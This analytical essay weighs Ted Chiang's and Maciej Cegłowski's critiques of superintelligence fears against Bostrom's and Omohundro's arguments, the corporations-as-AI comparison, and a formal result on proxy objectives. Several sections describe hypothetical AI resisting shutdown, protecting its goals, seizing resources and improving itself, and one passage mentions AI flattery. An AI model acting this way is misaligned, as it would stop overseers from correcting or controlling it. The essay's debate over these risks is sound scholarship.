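# Superintelligence Fears as a Portrait of Silicon Valley: The Critiques of Ted Chiang and Maciej Cegłowski

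## The two critics and the argument they reject

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some philosophers, computer scientists and technology executives fear that such a system could wipe out humanity while pursuing a goal that nobody meant to be dangerous. Two critics, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, replied that the people who hold this fear are describing themselves. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists "have unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Cegłowski had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk whose text he posted on his site Idle Words. He compared the believers to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who see their own shadows, cast by a flashlight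 on the side of the tent, and mistake them for a monster.

Cegłowski gave his talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia. He lived in California and worked in the tech industry, which he criticized in the talk for doing nothing for the poor people around it. The promise to save all of future humanity reminded him of communism, under which people had to put up with broken things until somebody fixed the world. Much of the talk is comedy, and he told the audience that he was caricaturing the case for AI risk to vaccinate them against it.

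BuzzFeed News published Chiang's essay on 18 December 2017, in a series by writers on the forces that had shaped the year. Chiang had by then published 15 stories in 25 years and won four Hugo and four Nebula awards for them, and the film *Arrival* had brought one of them to a much larger audience. He also worked as a freelance technical writer. Two days after the essay appeared, Salon (2017) ran an approving article about it from the news site AlterNet, which included the line about the devil in its first paragraph.

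Readers were still arguing about the talk almost ten years later, when the user thoughtpeddler posted *Superintelligence* to Hacker News, a forum for programmers, on 1 June 2026. Much of the early thread was off topic, but one reader valued the talk as a corrective to picturing AI as the God of Abraham. Another criticized its opening anecdote, in which physicists in 1945 checked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. The reader objected that nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI. The objection is fair, and Cegłowski partly supports it when he explains that the physicists trusted their answer because they understood the laws involved. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarizes the talk and disputes none of it.

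### The paperclip maximizer

The argument that both men reject comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This happens because a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. Bostrom chose paperclips because they are an arbitrary goal. As the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains, hardly anyone would build such a machine, and paperclips don't carry the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars.

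Chiang's essay uses the example of a strawberry-picking AI, which Elon Musk had described in an interview with *Vanity Fair* earlier in 2017. The AI keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, until its strategy for maximizing output is to destroy civilization and plant strawberries over the whole surface of the Earth.

The two critics' retellings leave out some of Bostrom's detail. In Cegłowski's version the paperclip machine "becomes sentient" before it turns dangerous, and Chiang says he does not worry about a superintelligent AI "waking up". Bostrom left open whether such a machine would have any inner life, and his argument does not depend on the answer. He also concluded in 2003 that the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could then help against other dangers such as weapons made with nanotechnology.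 One failure he listed was that the developers might build the machine to serve only themselves, which is close to what the two critics fear from Silicon Valley.

### Cegłowski's six premises

Bostrom set out the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Cegłowski reduced to six premises. He did this well enough to earn praise from the other side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, published a point-by-point reply in January 2017. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* disputes most of the talk but commends him for laying out Bostrom's full argument. The premises are these:

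1. Thinking minds exist, so thought is physically possible.
2. The mind arises from ordinary physics. With enough knowledge and the right technology, people could copy the structure of a brain and run it on electronics.
3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Evolution could produce a cheetah but had no direct path to a motorcycle; it had to produce people first, and they built the motorcycle. Much cleverer minds may likewise lie beyond the reach of evolution but within the reach of engineers.
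4. Computers can in principle still become smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude.
5. An artificial mind would work on the time scale of electronics, in microseconds where a brain takes hours. It could redesign itself and carry on without going through school again.
6. Whatever goals an AI had, it would want to improve itself, and it would go on doing so.

Cegłowski thinks most people will easily grant the second premise, and he treats the ceiling on intelligence as an empirical question that nobody can yet answer. The fifth and sixth premises are the frightening ones, because they turn a clever machine into a runaway one. He illustrates this with a robot that tells jokes. Its designers first improve it by hand, then start taking its advice once it is good enough. While they are home one weekend, the robot rebuilds itself repeatedly, mainly improving its ability to optimize. By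 Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any person who ever lived, and everyone who talks to it dies laughing.

This process, in which AI systems improve the design of AI systems and each gain makes the next one easier, is called recursive self-improvement. The idea is half a century older than the talk. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

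Good's reasoning leaves open how large each gain would be and how quickly the next would follow. It would still hold if each improvement were smaller than the last and progress levelled off. In 2003 Bostrom raised the possibility that going from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take days rather than years. In his most famous sentence, which the novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

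### What the machine would want

Five of the six premises on Cegłowski's list concern only ability, and the sixth adds only a desire for more of it. Together they imply a machine far more intelligent than people, but it could still be kind, or idle, or, as Chiang suggests, absorbed in mathematics that no human can follow. To conclude that such a machine would cause disaster, Bostrom needs two further claims, one about which goals it could have and one about what it would do to reach them. Cegłowski includes both claims in his account of the argument but doesn't list them as premises.

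The claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal might be, meaning what it wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could devote itself entirely to counting the grains of sand on one island.

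The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose, though Bostrom thinks a simple goal would be easier to build in than human-like values. He also admits some marginal exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The Philosophical Disquisitions blog essay *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out how much the book relies on claims about what could exist. When Bostrom answers objections to orthogonality in the book, he appeals to the possibility of a superintelligence with final goals so stable and strong that they override everything else.

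Cegłowski states the thesis more narrowly, as the claim that very complex beings can have simple motivations. The thesis also covers a superintelligence with complex goals unrelated to human welfare, which people would have no more reason to welcome.

The claim about means explains why a harmless-looking goal would not keep a machine harmless. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His clearest example is in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk he gave in March 2008. He described a robot that cares only about chess and said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it would play no more chess. It will try to acquire space, time, energy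 and matter, because nearly any task goes better with more of them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in the process. It will protect its goal, because a change would mean less chess in the future. It will also try to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help in every later game.

Bostrom refined this in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People fill out tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so.

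Giving the machine a modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if the agent had nothing better to do, it would keep checking. He grants that expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to gather resources or that faces equally powerful competitors.

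MIRI's correction of Cegłowski concerns this thesis. The sixth premise is that an AI will want to improve itself whatever its goals. MIRI objected that Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, if it is feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals. The 2012 paper supports MIRI's reading. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and an agent may prefer to have less intelligence if it uses a lot of resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

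Cegłowski had some basis for the stronger version, though. Omohundro told the Memphis audience that almost every sufficiently powerful system would head this way, and that trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was probably hopeless. The difference still matters for Cegłowski's talk, because one brilliant but unambitious mind refutes a claim about all minds but not a claim about many. Bostrom also argues that an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would place a very high value on making itself smarter, and this is the case that worries him most.

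### Where the critics part

Chiang and Cegłowski reach the same image from different complaints. Chiang's is about capitalism. He argues that the machine people fear already exists as the corporation, and that capitalism erodes the judgement of the people who run corporations. He mostly names large, established companies (Google, Facebook and Amazon), and he is most troubled by their power over markets. He wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but he does not ask anyone to abandon it completely.

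Cegłowski is angry at clever programmers, rich investors and self-described rationalists, and at the culture they have made. He thought the worst effect of the fear was that people who believe superintelligence is imminent start to behave the way they imagine it would, and he coined the phrase "AI cosplay" for this. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now leads OpenAI. Cegłowski also worries about power, especially surveillance, but his remedies are cultural. He recommends better science fiction, above all the novels of the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, and he urges ordinary programmers to ignore the geniuses in charge and think through the ethics of AI as it actually exists.

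The two also differ in how much they engage with Bostrom's reasoning. Cegłowski addresses it directly, dividing his objections into the inside view, which judges a claim by its arguments, and the outside view, which judges it by the kind of people and movement that hold it. MIRI counted eleven objections of each sort. Chiang spends only a few sentences on whether the machine could exist. He calls superintelligence too poorly defined to support one picture of it over another, remarks that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, are no use for cooking scrambled eggs, and then returns to the companies. His criticism of Facebook, even if correct, doesn't settle whether to fear a superintelligence.

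That is reason enough to take the critique apart. Scott Alexander had begun to do so within a month of Chiang's essay. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) deals with the comparison to corporations and then, separately, with projection, the habit of attributing one's own traits to something else without noticing. Between them the two critics make at least six claims, and some could be true while others are false:

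- Corporations already behave like the machine that technologists fear, closely enough for the likeness to explain the fear.
- A system with real intelligence would step back and ask whether its goal was a good idea.
- Intelligence alone would not give a machine the power to take over, and a machine could not simply make itself smarter without limit.
- The fear comes from the character and culture of the people who hold it, and this is a reason to trust it less.
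- Worry about superintelligence draws attention away from what technology companies are doing now.
- Markets do not reward companies for restraint, even when the people in charge can see where they are heading. If Chiang is right about this, it should hold for the companies that build AI.

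## Chiang's argument that the dangerous machine is a corporation

Chiang never set out his argument in steps. His essay moves through examples and jokes, such as the strawberry-picking AI that pitches an investor on a "long overdue disruption of global land use policy". Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Many technologists think that a machine like Musk's strawberry picker is a real danger, although the story sounds absurd to most people.
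2. Nothing in the idea of superintelligence favours that story. The idea is so poorly defined, Chiang writes, that one could just as well picture a kindly genie that puts the whole world right, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems too abstract for any human to follow.
3. Silicon Valley's companies already behave like the strawberry picker. They pursue a single goal without regard to consequences, and every startup wishes it could grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and end up with an absolute monopoly.
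4. The companies and the imagined machine lack the same two restraints. One is insight, Chiang's word for recognizing patterns in one's own behaviour and asking whether one's course is a good idea. The other is control from outside.
5. Technologists therefore picture this machine because they are used to companies like it, and not because they have evidence that it is coming.

Chiang concludes that the fear of superintelligence reflects Silicon Valley itself, and that the corporation is what we need to restrain. He wants regulation and wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism.

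### The likeness and the missing controls

Chiang's main example for the third premise is Uber. The company wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Uber presented this as disrupting the auto loan industry, but Chiang says everyone else recognized it as predatory lending. He also mentions Facebook's motto, "Move fast and break things". Facebook later changed it to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", but Chiang notes that the stability applied only to what Facebook had built.

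The Uber case only loosely resembles Musk's story of the strawberry-picking AI, in which nobody chooses the harm and it is a side effect of a task that looks harmless. Uber's managers chose the terms of the loans, so the case is at least as good an example of ordinary hard bargaining as of a machine that ignores consequences.

Chiang argued that people expect governments to supply the oversight corporations lack, but that governments had left the internet almost entirely unregulated. In 1996 John Perry Barlow declared in a manifesto that governments had no jurisdiction over cyberspace, and people in technology had treated this as an axiom ever since. Antitrust law did little to restrain Google, Facebook and Amazon, because they had come to dominate their markets without raising prices for consumers and so didn't meet the traditional criteria for a monopoly.

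Chiang finds the same gap in the stories about AI. If you suggest that people would never give a machine so much autonomy, he writes, the believers reply that you have misunderstood the situation and that an "off" button doesn't apply. He thinks they assume that the machine will share Silicon Valley's libertarian attitude and ask only who is going to stop it. This is unfair to them. Omohundro argues that a chess robot would resist being switched off only because it could no longer play chess. Whether or not he is right, his argument doesn't depend on libertarianism.

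Some people have proposed making any superintelligent AI "friendly", meaning its goals would match human goals. Chiang finds this ironic, because society never taught corporations a sense of ethics and did nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good. He suspects friendly AI is just more fun to think about than industry regulation, the way a zombie apocalypse is more fun to think about than global warming.

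The irony is real, but it supports those who fear superintelligence at least as much as it supports Chiang. Facebook is made up of people, who have consciences and live under laws. If society could not make even Facebook serve the public good, that is a reason to expect more trouble from a machine that has no conscience and is not subject to law.

### The genie and the mathematician

The second premise matters most. If there are good independent reasons to expect a dangerous machine, technologists don't need their memories of startups to imagine one, and Chiang's explanation of the fear is unnecessary.

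Several readers attacked this premise in the comments on Slate Star Codex's January 2018 reply. One argued that if a superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, only someone who lacked imagination would think most of them safe to live with. Another wrote that if the mathematician cared only about proving theorems and were powerful enough, he would turn the atoms of your body into more of his own brain and prove better theorems. A third added that even a harmless mathematician, publishing proofs in obscure journals, would not prevent some other AI from taking over the world.

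The comment about atoms describes a simple case of instrumental convergence, so one of Chiang's two examples of a harmless superintelligence may not be harmless. The comment about a billion forms points to a logical problem. If the idea is so vague that every picture is equally justified, then the frightening picture is as justified as the soothing ones. Someone who accepts this should be uncertain about the danger, but Chiang is not worried. He could reply that people who want society to act on one picture have the burden of supporting it. That would be a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that disaster is coming, but it would not show that there is nothing to fear.

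As a remedy, Chiang wants corporations to "wake up", by which he means recognize the consequences of their behaviour and see that increasing market share is not a good enough reason to ignore everything else. He complains about the lack of regulation but doesn't propose a particular law.

Chiang's appeal to companies is also hard to reconcile with what he says earlier in the essay. He argues there that capitalism doesn't reward executives for using their insight, and that it erodes that insight by making them replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides". If that is true, a company would get no reward for a change of heart, and Chiang gives no reason to expect a company to have one.

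### Two readings of the essay

People who argue about the essay often have different conclusions in mind. On the weak reading, capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons people give for fearing AI. On the strong reading, this resemblance shows that the danger from AI is not real.

Some of Chiang's lines support only the weak reading. He writes that we are "already surrounded by machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight", and that we call them corporations. He says he is "far more concerned about" the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligence, so he ranks the two worries without dismissing either. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* read the essay this way, as a warning that predatory capitalism might finally destroy life on Earth.

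Chiang also makes stronger claims. He grants that believers are probably sincere in their fears, but adds, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He says the fears reflect technologists' inability to "conceive of moderation as a virtue". Taken literally, the first quotation means only that sincerity doesn't prove danger. But he also makes a claim about AI itself when he writes that "We don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division".

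The headline also encouraged the strong reading. In the essay's original title, as the blogger Paul Robert Lloyd gives it, the real danger to civilization is runaway capitalism and not AI, and Alexander cites the essay under the same title in his reply. The title is weak evidence of what Chiang meant, since writers often don't choose their headlines. Chiang told Julien Crockett (2025), in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* interview *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that he had not picked the title of a later essay on AI and art.

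The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires Chiang's fiction, read the essay in the strong sense. In *Two excellent contemporary writers*, Häggström (2018) summarizes Chiang as arguing that superintelligent AI and capitalism both relentlessly optimize for something that doesn't entirely match human well-being, but that capitalism exists and superintelligent AI does not, so only capitalism poses a real danger. Häggström calls that conclusion a non sequitur.

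He is right that it doesn't follow, because the existence of one thing doesn't show whether a similar thing will exist too. Alexander made the same point about fusion power in a post to which Häggström said he had nothing to add. Fusion plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

Häggström does attribute to Chiang an argument he didn't quite make, that superintelligence is harmless because nobody has built it yet. Chiang comes closest when he remarks that robots were still a long way from cooking scrambled eggs. He bases his strong conclusion on the vagueness of the idea and the psychology of the people who believe it. Alexander's readers found the problem with the argument from vagueness, and the psychology is a separate matter.

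Chiang had defenders in the same comment thread. A reader called komponisto wrote that the essay is about capitalism, not AI, and argues that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that tech billionaires fear AI. In komponisto's view, this could count against the danger from AI only if capitalism were safe, and Chiang believes the opposite. Another reader, danielsodash, thought that Chiang was using the billionaires' fears as a lens and that his view of AI was neutral, or at worst complacent. He proposed worrying about both capitalism and AI, since capitalism could run away with even the rather dumb AI of 2018. A third, yodelyak, argued that the companies most likely to build a self-improving AI put money first, so making society less like unrestrained capitalism would be part of making AI safe.

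The defenders are right about the essay's main subject, but telling people not to worry about DeepMind is still a position on AI. It is an odd one for Chiang, because DeepMind belongs to Google, one of the companies he says lack both insight and outside control. If he is right about Google, that is a reason to watch its AI laboratory more closely. His political proposals also don't depend on the strong conclusion. The case for regulating Google, Facebook and Amazon would be just as good if superintelligence were a serious danger, and on yodelyak's view it would be better.

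### The Denmark test

Chiang returned to the subject in 2021 on the *Ezra Klein Show* podcast. Asked whether we should fear superintelligent AI, he replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", according to Kristian Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He thought this was true of most fears of technology. In his view, people are afraid of how capitalism will use a technology against them, and technology and capitalism have become so intertwined that it is hard to tell them apart.

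Chiang's reason was a thought experiment, which the blogger Jason Kottke, in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, copied from the transcript. Chiang imagined that the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone, and perhaps free college and some version of a basic income. He thought people would then worry about a new technology "much, much less than we do now". In his view, people mostly worry about losing their jobs and having harder lives, which happens when companies use machines to cut costs. With strong safety nets, he said, people could weigh the pros and cons of a technology as a technology, though he did not claim that every technology would become benign.

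Chiang's test is whether a fear remains when the economy changes but the technology stays the same. It works well for unemployment, since a Dane who loses her job to software still has her health care, but it works badly for superintelligence. The AI in Musk's example would cover Denmark in strawberry fields too. Bostrom's paperclip machine goes wrong because well-meaning programmers make a mistake, which they could also make in a public laboratory. A gentler economy might give them less reason to hurry, but they would still have to get the goal right. By Chiang's own test, the fear of superintelligence is one of the exceptions allowed by his claim that most fears about technology are fears about capitalism.

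Denmark is also capitalist, so the test compares one kind of capitalism with another, and Chiang said he had in mind the kind practised in the United States. This fits the 2017 essay, in which he asked for capitalism to change, not to end.

In a *New Yorker* essay published around the time of the podcast, Chiang also argued that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. This argument is about the machine itself and has nothing to do with capitalism. The strong reading of the 2017 essay depends on an argument of this kind.

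When Klein (2023) quoted Chiang's remark two years later in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, he added that there is also plenty to worry about when the state controls technology, and that many governments had already put AI to alarming uses. One of Alexander's readers had similarly complained about the 2017 essay that bad incentives are a problem in any economic system. Both are right that people can fear how the powerful will use a technology without fearing capitalism.

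In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Chiang's remark and tries to separate two kinds of fear that he warns are easy to conflate. Some concern technological problems, such as an AI mixing up facts or falling for a stupid trick. Others concern incentives, such as who benefits from AI and who pays for its electricity. Schneier imagines an AI assistant for doctors. It could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens.

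Schneier's own examples show that his division is hard to apply. He lists flattery, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but he attributes it to developers' choice to train models that please. Still, his division is more useful than Chiang's slogan because it allows for a machine that fails in ways its owners don't want.

### From mirror to tool

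In 2017 Chiang treated AI mostly as a story that technologists told, one that reflected their own companies. By 2023 companies were selling chatbots to the public, and he looked for a new metaphor. "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", his *New Yorker* essay from that year, opens with the common comparison of powerful AI to a genie. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, as a warning about machines that do what you tell them instead of what you want. Chiang proposed thinking of AI as a management consultancy like McKinsey, which helps companies cut their costs.

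*Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the core of the argument at length. Chiang says that an AI that obeys people completely and repeatedly checks that it hasn't misunderstood its instructions could easily do as much harm as McKinsey has. He argues that building an AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions would not help, because large companies would prefer one that does more for their shareholders, just as they would hire McKinsey over a consultancy with scruples.

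This is a better argument than the one from 2017. Chiang assumes that technologists get the obedient machine they hope for and still identifies a danger. The argument also doesn't rely on a likeness between companies and machines, so Häggström's objection doesn't apply. One of Schneier's readers complained that Chiang writes as if nobody could be both a worker and a shareholder. That is a fair criticism of Chiang's view of society, but an obedient AI could still do the harm he describes.

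Chiang did not give up the older claim, however. The doomsday scenario in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* is "A.I.-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class", rather than a planet made of paperclips. According to a summary by NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, he was not convinced that AI would develop goals of its own and stop people from turning it off. He told TIME the same year that a computer making itself superintelligent is "a really interesting story idea", and that he found it jarring to hear people talk as if it would happen. The McKinsey argument doesn't support this confidence, because the danger it describes from obedient machines could exist alongside a danger from disobedient ones.

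In the 2025 interview with Crockett, Chiang presented the argument as a dilemma. He asked whether anyone would want the oil company ExxonMobil to have an AI that is better than people at accomplishing tasks and does exactly what it is told. But he said no corporation would buy an AI that ignored its users' instructions and did what was best for the world. He had come to dislike the phrase "the alignment problem", which refers to the problem of making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend. He doubted that it differs from the old problems of how to be a good person and build a good society. He said that large corporations behave much worse than most of their employees, and he did not think that solving a math problem could fix that.

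The ExxonMobil case shows that obedience is not enough, but not that it is unnecessary, since an AI that ignored ExxonMobil might be no better for everyone else. Chiang also says that people who talk about aligning AI imagine everything would be okay once they solved the programming problem. But Bostrom, at least, had already listed developers building a superintelligence to serve only themselves as a possible failure in 2003.

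The comparison with a tool depends on Chiang's further claim that AI systems have no preferences, and that this will be true of any system built in the foreseeable future. He made the claim to Crockett while discussing whether people should treat AI systems with respect, and compared the systems to a woodworker's chisel, which doesn't want to be sharp. If he is right, nobody owes a chatbot any consideration. But Omohundro's robot could be dangerous without wants in that sense, as long as it selects whichever actions lead to more chess.

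Chiang's language about capitalism has also become harsher. In August 2025, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, quoted him as saying that capitalism's goal "is to turn the entire world into a widget factory", with AI as a powerful means of doing it. Intentionally or not, this retells Bostrom's story with capitalism as the maximizer and AI as one of its machines.

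In an interview published in June 2025, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), Chiang gave a more specific account of how the profit motive shapes AI, one that doesn't depend on what a superintelligence would do. He compares the really useful kind of machine learning to an electron microscope, which helps experts see patterns they would otherwise miss, but nobody makes a billion dollars selling electron microscopes. A company that has spent billions on generative AI has to sell it to almost everyone, so it offers a product that promises to save effort, including the effort of thinking. Some politicians then found that this suited them too.

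Chiang's proposed remedy has changed along with his diagnosis. In 2017 he asked companies to have a change of heart. In a conversation that e-flux (2024) published, he repeated a saying he had used in 2017, that people can imagine the end of the world more easily than the end of capitalism. This time he added the novelist Ursula Le Guin's reply that the power of capitalism seems inescapable, but so did the divine right of kings. He told Crockett that his view of technology had grown darker as he noticed how often people use it to accumulate wealth. "I don't think capitalism will solve the problems that capitalism creates", he said, and he would be more optimistic if society could stop new technology from making a few people extremely rich. His argument no longer relies on companies to reform themselves, which was the weak point of the 2017 essay.

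Chiang made a similar argument in 2026. In Gamereactor's *Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has already dismissed the romanticised idea of AI*, an interview from the Celsius 232 festival in Spain, he said the question in science fiction used to be whether you should let a machine make your decisions, which he found philosophically interesting. He said the question now is whether you should let Amazon make them, and he thinks the answer is clearly no.

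In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), the novelist Charlie Jane Anders asked Chiang about the writer Ali Alkhatib's definition of AI as an ideological project to shift authority away from individuals and towards centralized power. Chiang found the definition useful. He said it was very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour, and very hard to see the reverse.

Schneier's 2026 essay offers at least a partial answer. In Switzerland, public research funders, universities and supercomputing centres built an AI model called Apertus on existing public computers, using hydropower and data licensed for the purpose. Apertus doesn't give workers any particular means of resisting their employers, but its developers had no shareholders to serve.

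## How far a corporation resembles a goal-maximizing machine

Writers had been describing companies as machines with goals of their own for almost seventy years before Chiang did. Some took the comparison as a warning about AI, and others as a reason to stop worrying about it. Which of them is right depends on what a company and a goal-pursuing machine have in common.

### Seventy years of the comparison

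The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he described corporations, armies, government bureaus and large laboratories as "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that whether people hand their decisions to these or to machines of metal, they will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions. He also recalled the lesson of fairy tales that anyone who gets three wishes should be very careful what to wish for. For Wiener, then, corporations and computers are both dangerous because they may carry out badly chosen instructions.

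The statistician Cosma Shalizi developed the idea differently in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. "Singularity" is a common name for the moment when machine intelligence transforms the world in ways no one can predict. Shalizi said that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. It had produced vast, inhuman systems for processing information, markets and bureaucracies, which kept expanding and treated people as disposable. He called this a semi-crank notion of his, but he worded it carefully. He wrote that the systems had a "drive" to expand, because "purpose" sounded too human, and that they were not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence. Shalizi therefore claimed less than Chiang, who later described companies as pursuing one goal and ignoring everything else.

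The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers came closer to Chiang's position. Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small, but said few people recognize that corporations are artificial intelligent agents already sharing the planet with them. He wanted society to find ways to make corporations behave responsibly.

People on LessWrong, a forum where many people who fear superintelligence discuss it, had also noticed the likeness. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") told readers that they probably already belonged to an AI with human components. Another post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, argued that organizations have preferences and a great deal of power to achieve them, which its author found reassuring.

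The best-known version of the comparison came from the science fiction novelist Charles Stross, less than two weeks after Chiang's essay. In a December 2017 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Leipzig, he called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He posted the text as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). The term "slow AI" has lasted. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) uses it for markets, bureaucracies and democracies, and the education blog post *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) retells Stross's argument for teachers.

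Stross applied instrumental convergence to business. Companies have different stated goals, such as making electric cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance, but they all need revenue as a means to those goals, because a company that fails to bring in money goes bankrupt or gets bought. Companies usually earn revenue by doing what they say they do, but sometimes they try to change the law so that they get money regardless. His main example was the car industry, along with oil, road building and accident insurance. He said road accidents killed about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. He also credited regulators with seat belts and crumple zones.

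Stross shared some of Chiang's scorn for the people who fear superintelligence. He called Musk's alarm "curiously mirror-blind", dismissed the Singularity as reinvented Christianity, and saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon. But he drew a worrying prediction about AI from the history of corporations. The law already deals badly with companies that lobby and bribe, and Stross expected it to do even worse with "true AIs", which would develop too fast for it.

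Shalizi returned to his idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell in an *Economist* essay, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023). In a novel by H. P. Lovecraft, shoggoths are formless monsters that were made as servants and rebelled against their creators. A popular internet drawing shows a chatbot as a shoggoth behind a friendly mask. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), his note on the essay, Shalizi accepts the drawing as accurate but calls language models recent and minor members of an old family of monsters.

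In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) argued that markets, bureaucracies, opinion polls and language models all condense information. A company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, because the price contains what it needs to know. Bureaucratic categories condense citizens' lives, polls condense public opinion, and language models condense an enormous amount of writing. Farrell, who thanked Chiang for his comments, concluded that anyone who understands this will stop worrying about the Singularity. In his view, machine learning systems will not rise up against people any more, or any less, than markets and bureaucracies already have.

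That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. Farrell shows that prices and language models both summarize what people know, but not that they are alike in every way that affects how dangerous they are. A price takes no steps towards a goal, but a company can set a language model to work through a long task by itself.

The Cambridge political scientist David Runciman wrote the longest treatment, a 2023 book called *The Handover*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he describes modern states and corporations as machine-like "artificial persons" that pursue projects for longer than a human lifetime and handle more data than any individual could. According to the university TUM, he compared government to an algorithm in a lecture in Munich, and said that a state, like Google or Meta, expresses our collective selves without a soul or a conscience. But Kirkus Reviews also quotes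 him as saying that corporations and states are "both like and unlike AIs". A *New Yorker* critic, quoted in the publisher's description on Apple Books, understood him to mean that an alliance between a democratic government and a fairly safe AI could still derail civilization. Merion West's reviewer read the book as a plea for democratic states to discipline the people who control the technology.

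### An objective that leaves something out

The most precise similarity between companies and badly designed machines is that both pursue a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically what happens when a capable agent pursues such a target.

Their model has a human and a robot. The human cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The human can change the world only through the robot, and can describe only some of the features to it. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise a score that depends only on the features the human described.

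The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the robot's score ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof does not assume that the robot dislikes people or wants power. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something that counts toward the score. That would raise the score, so the world would not yet have settled.

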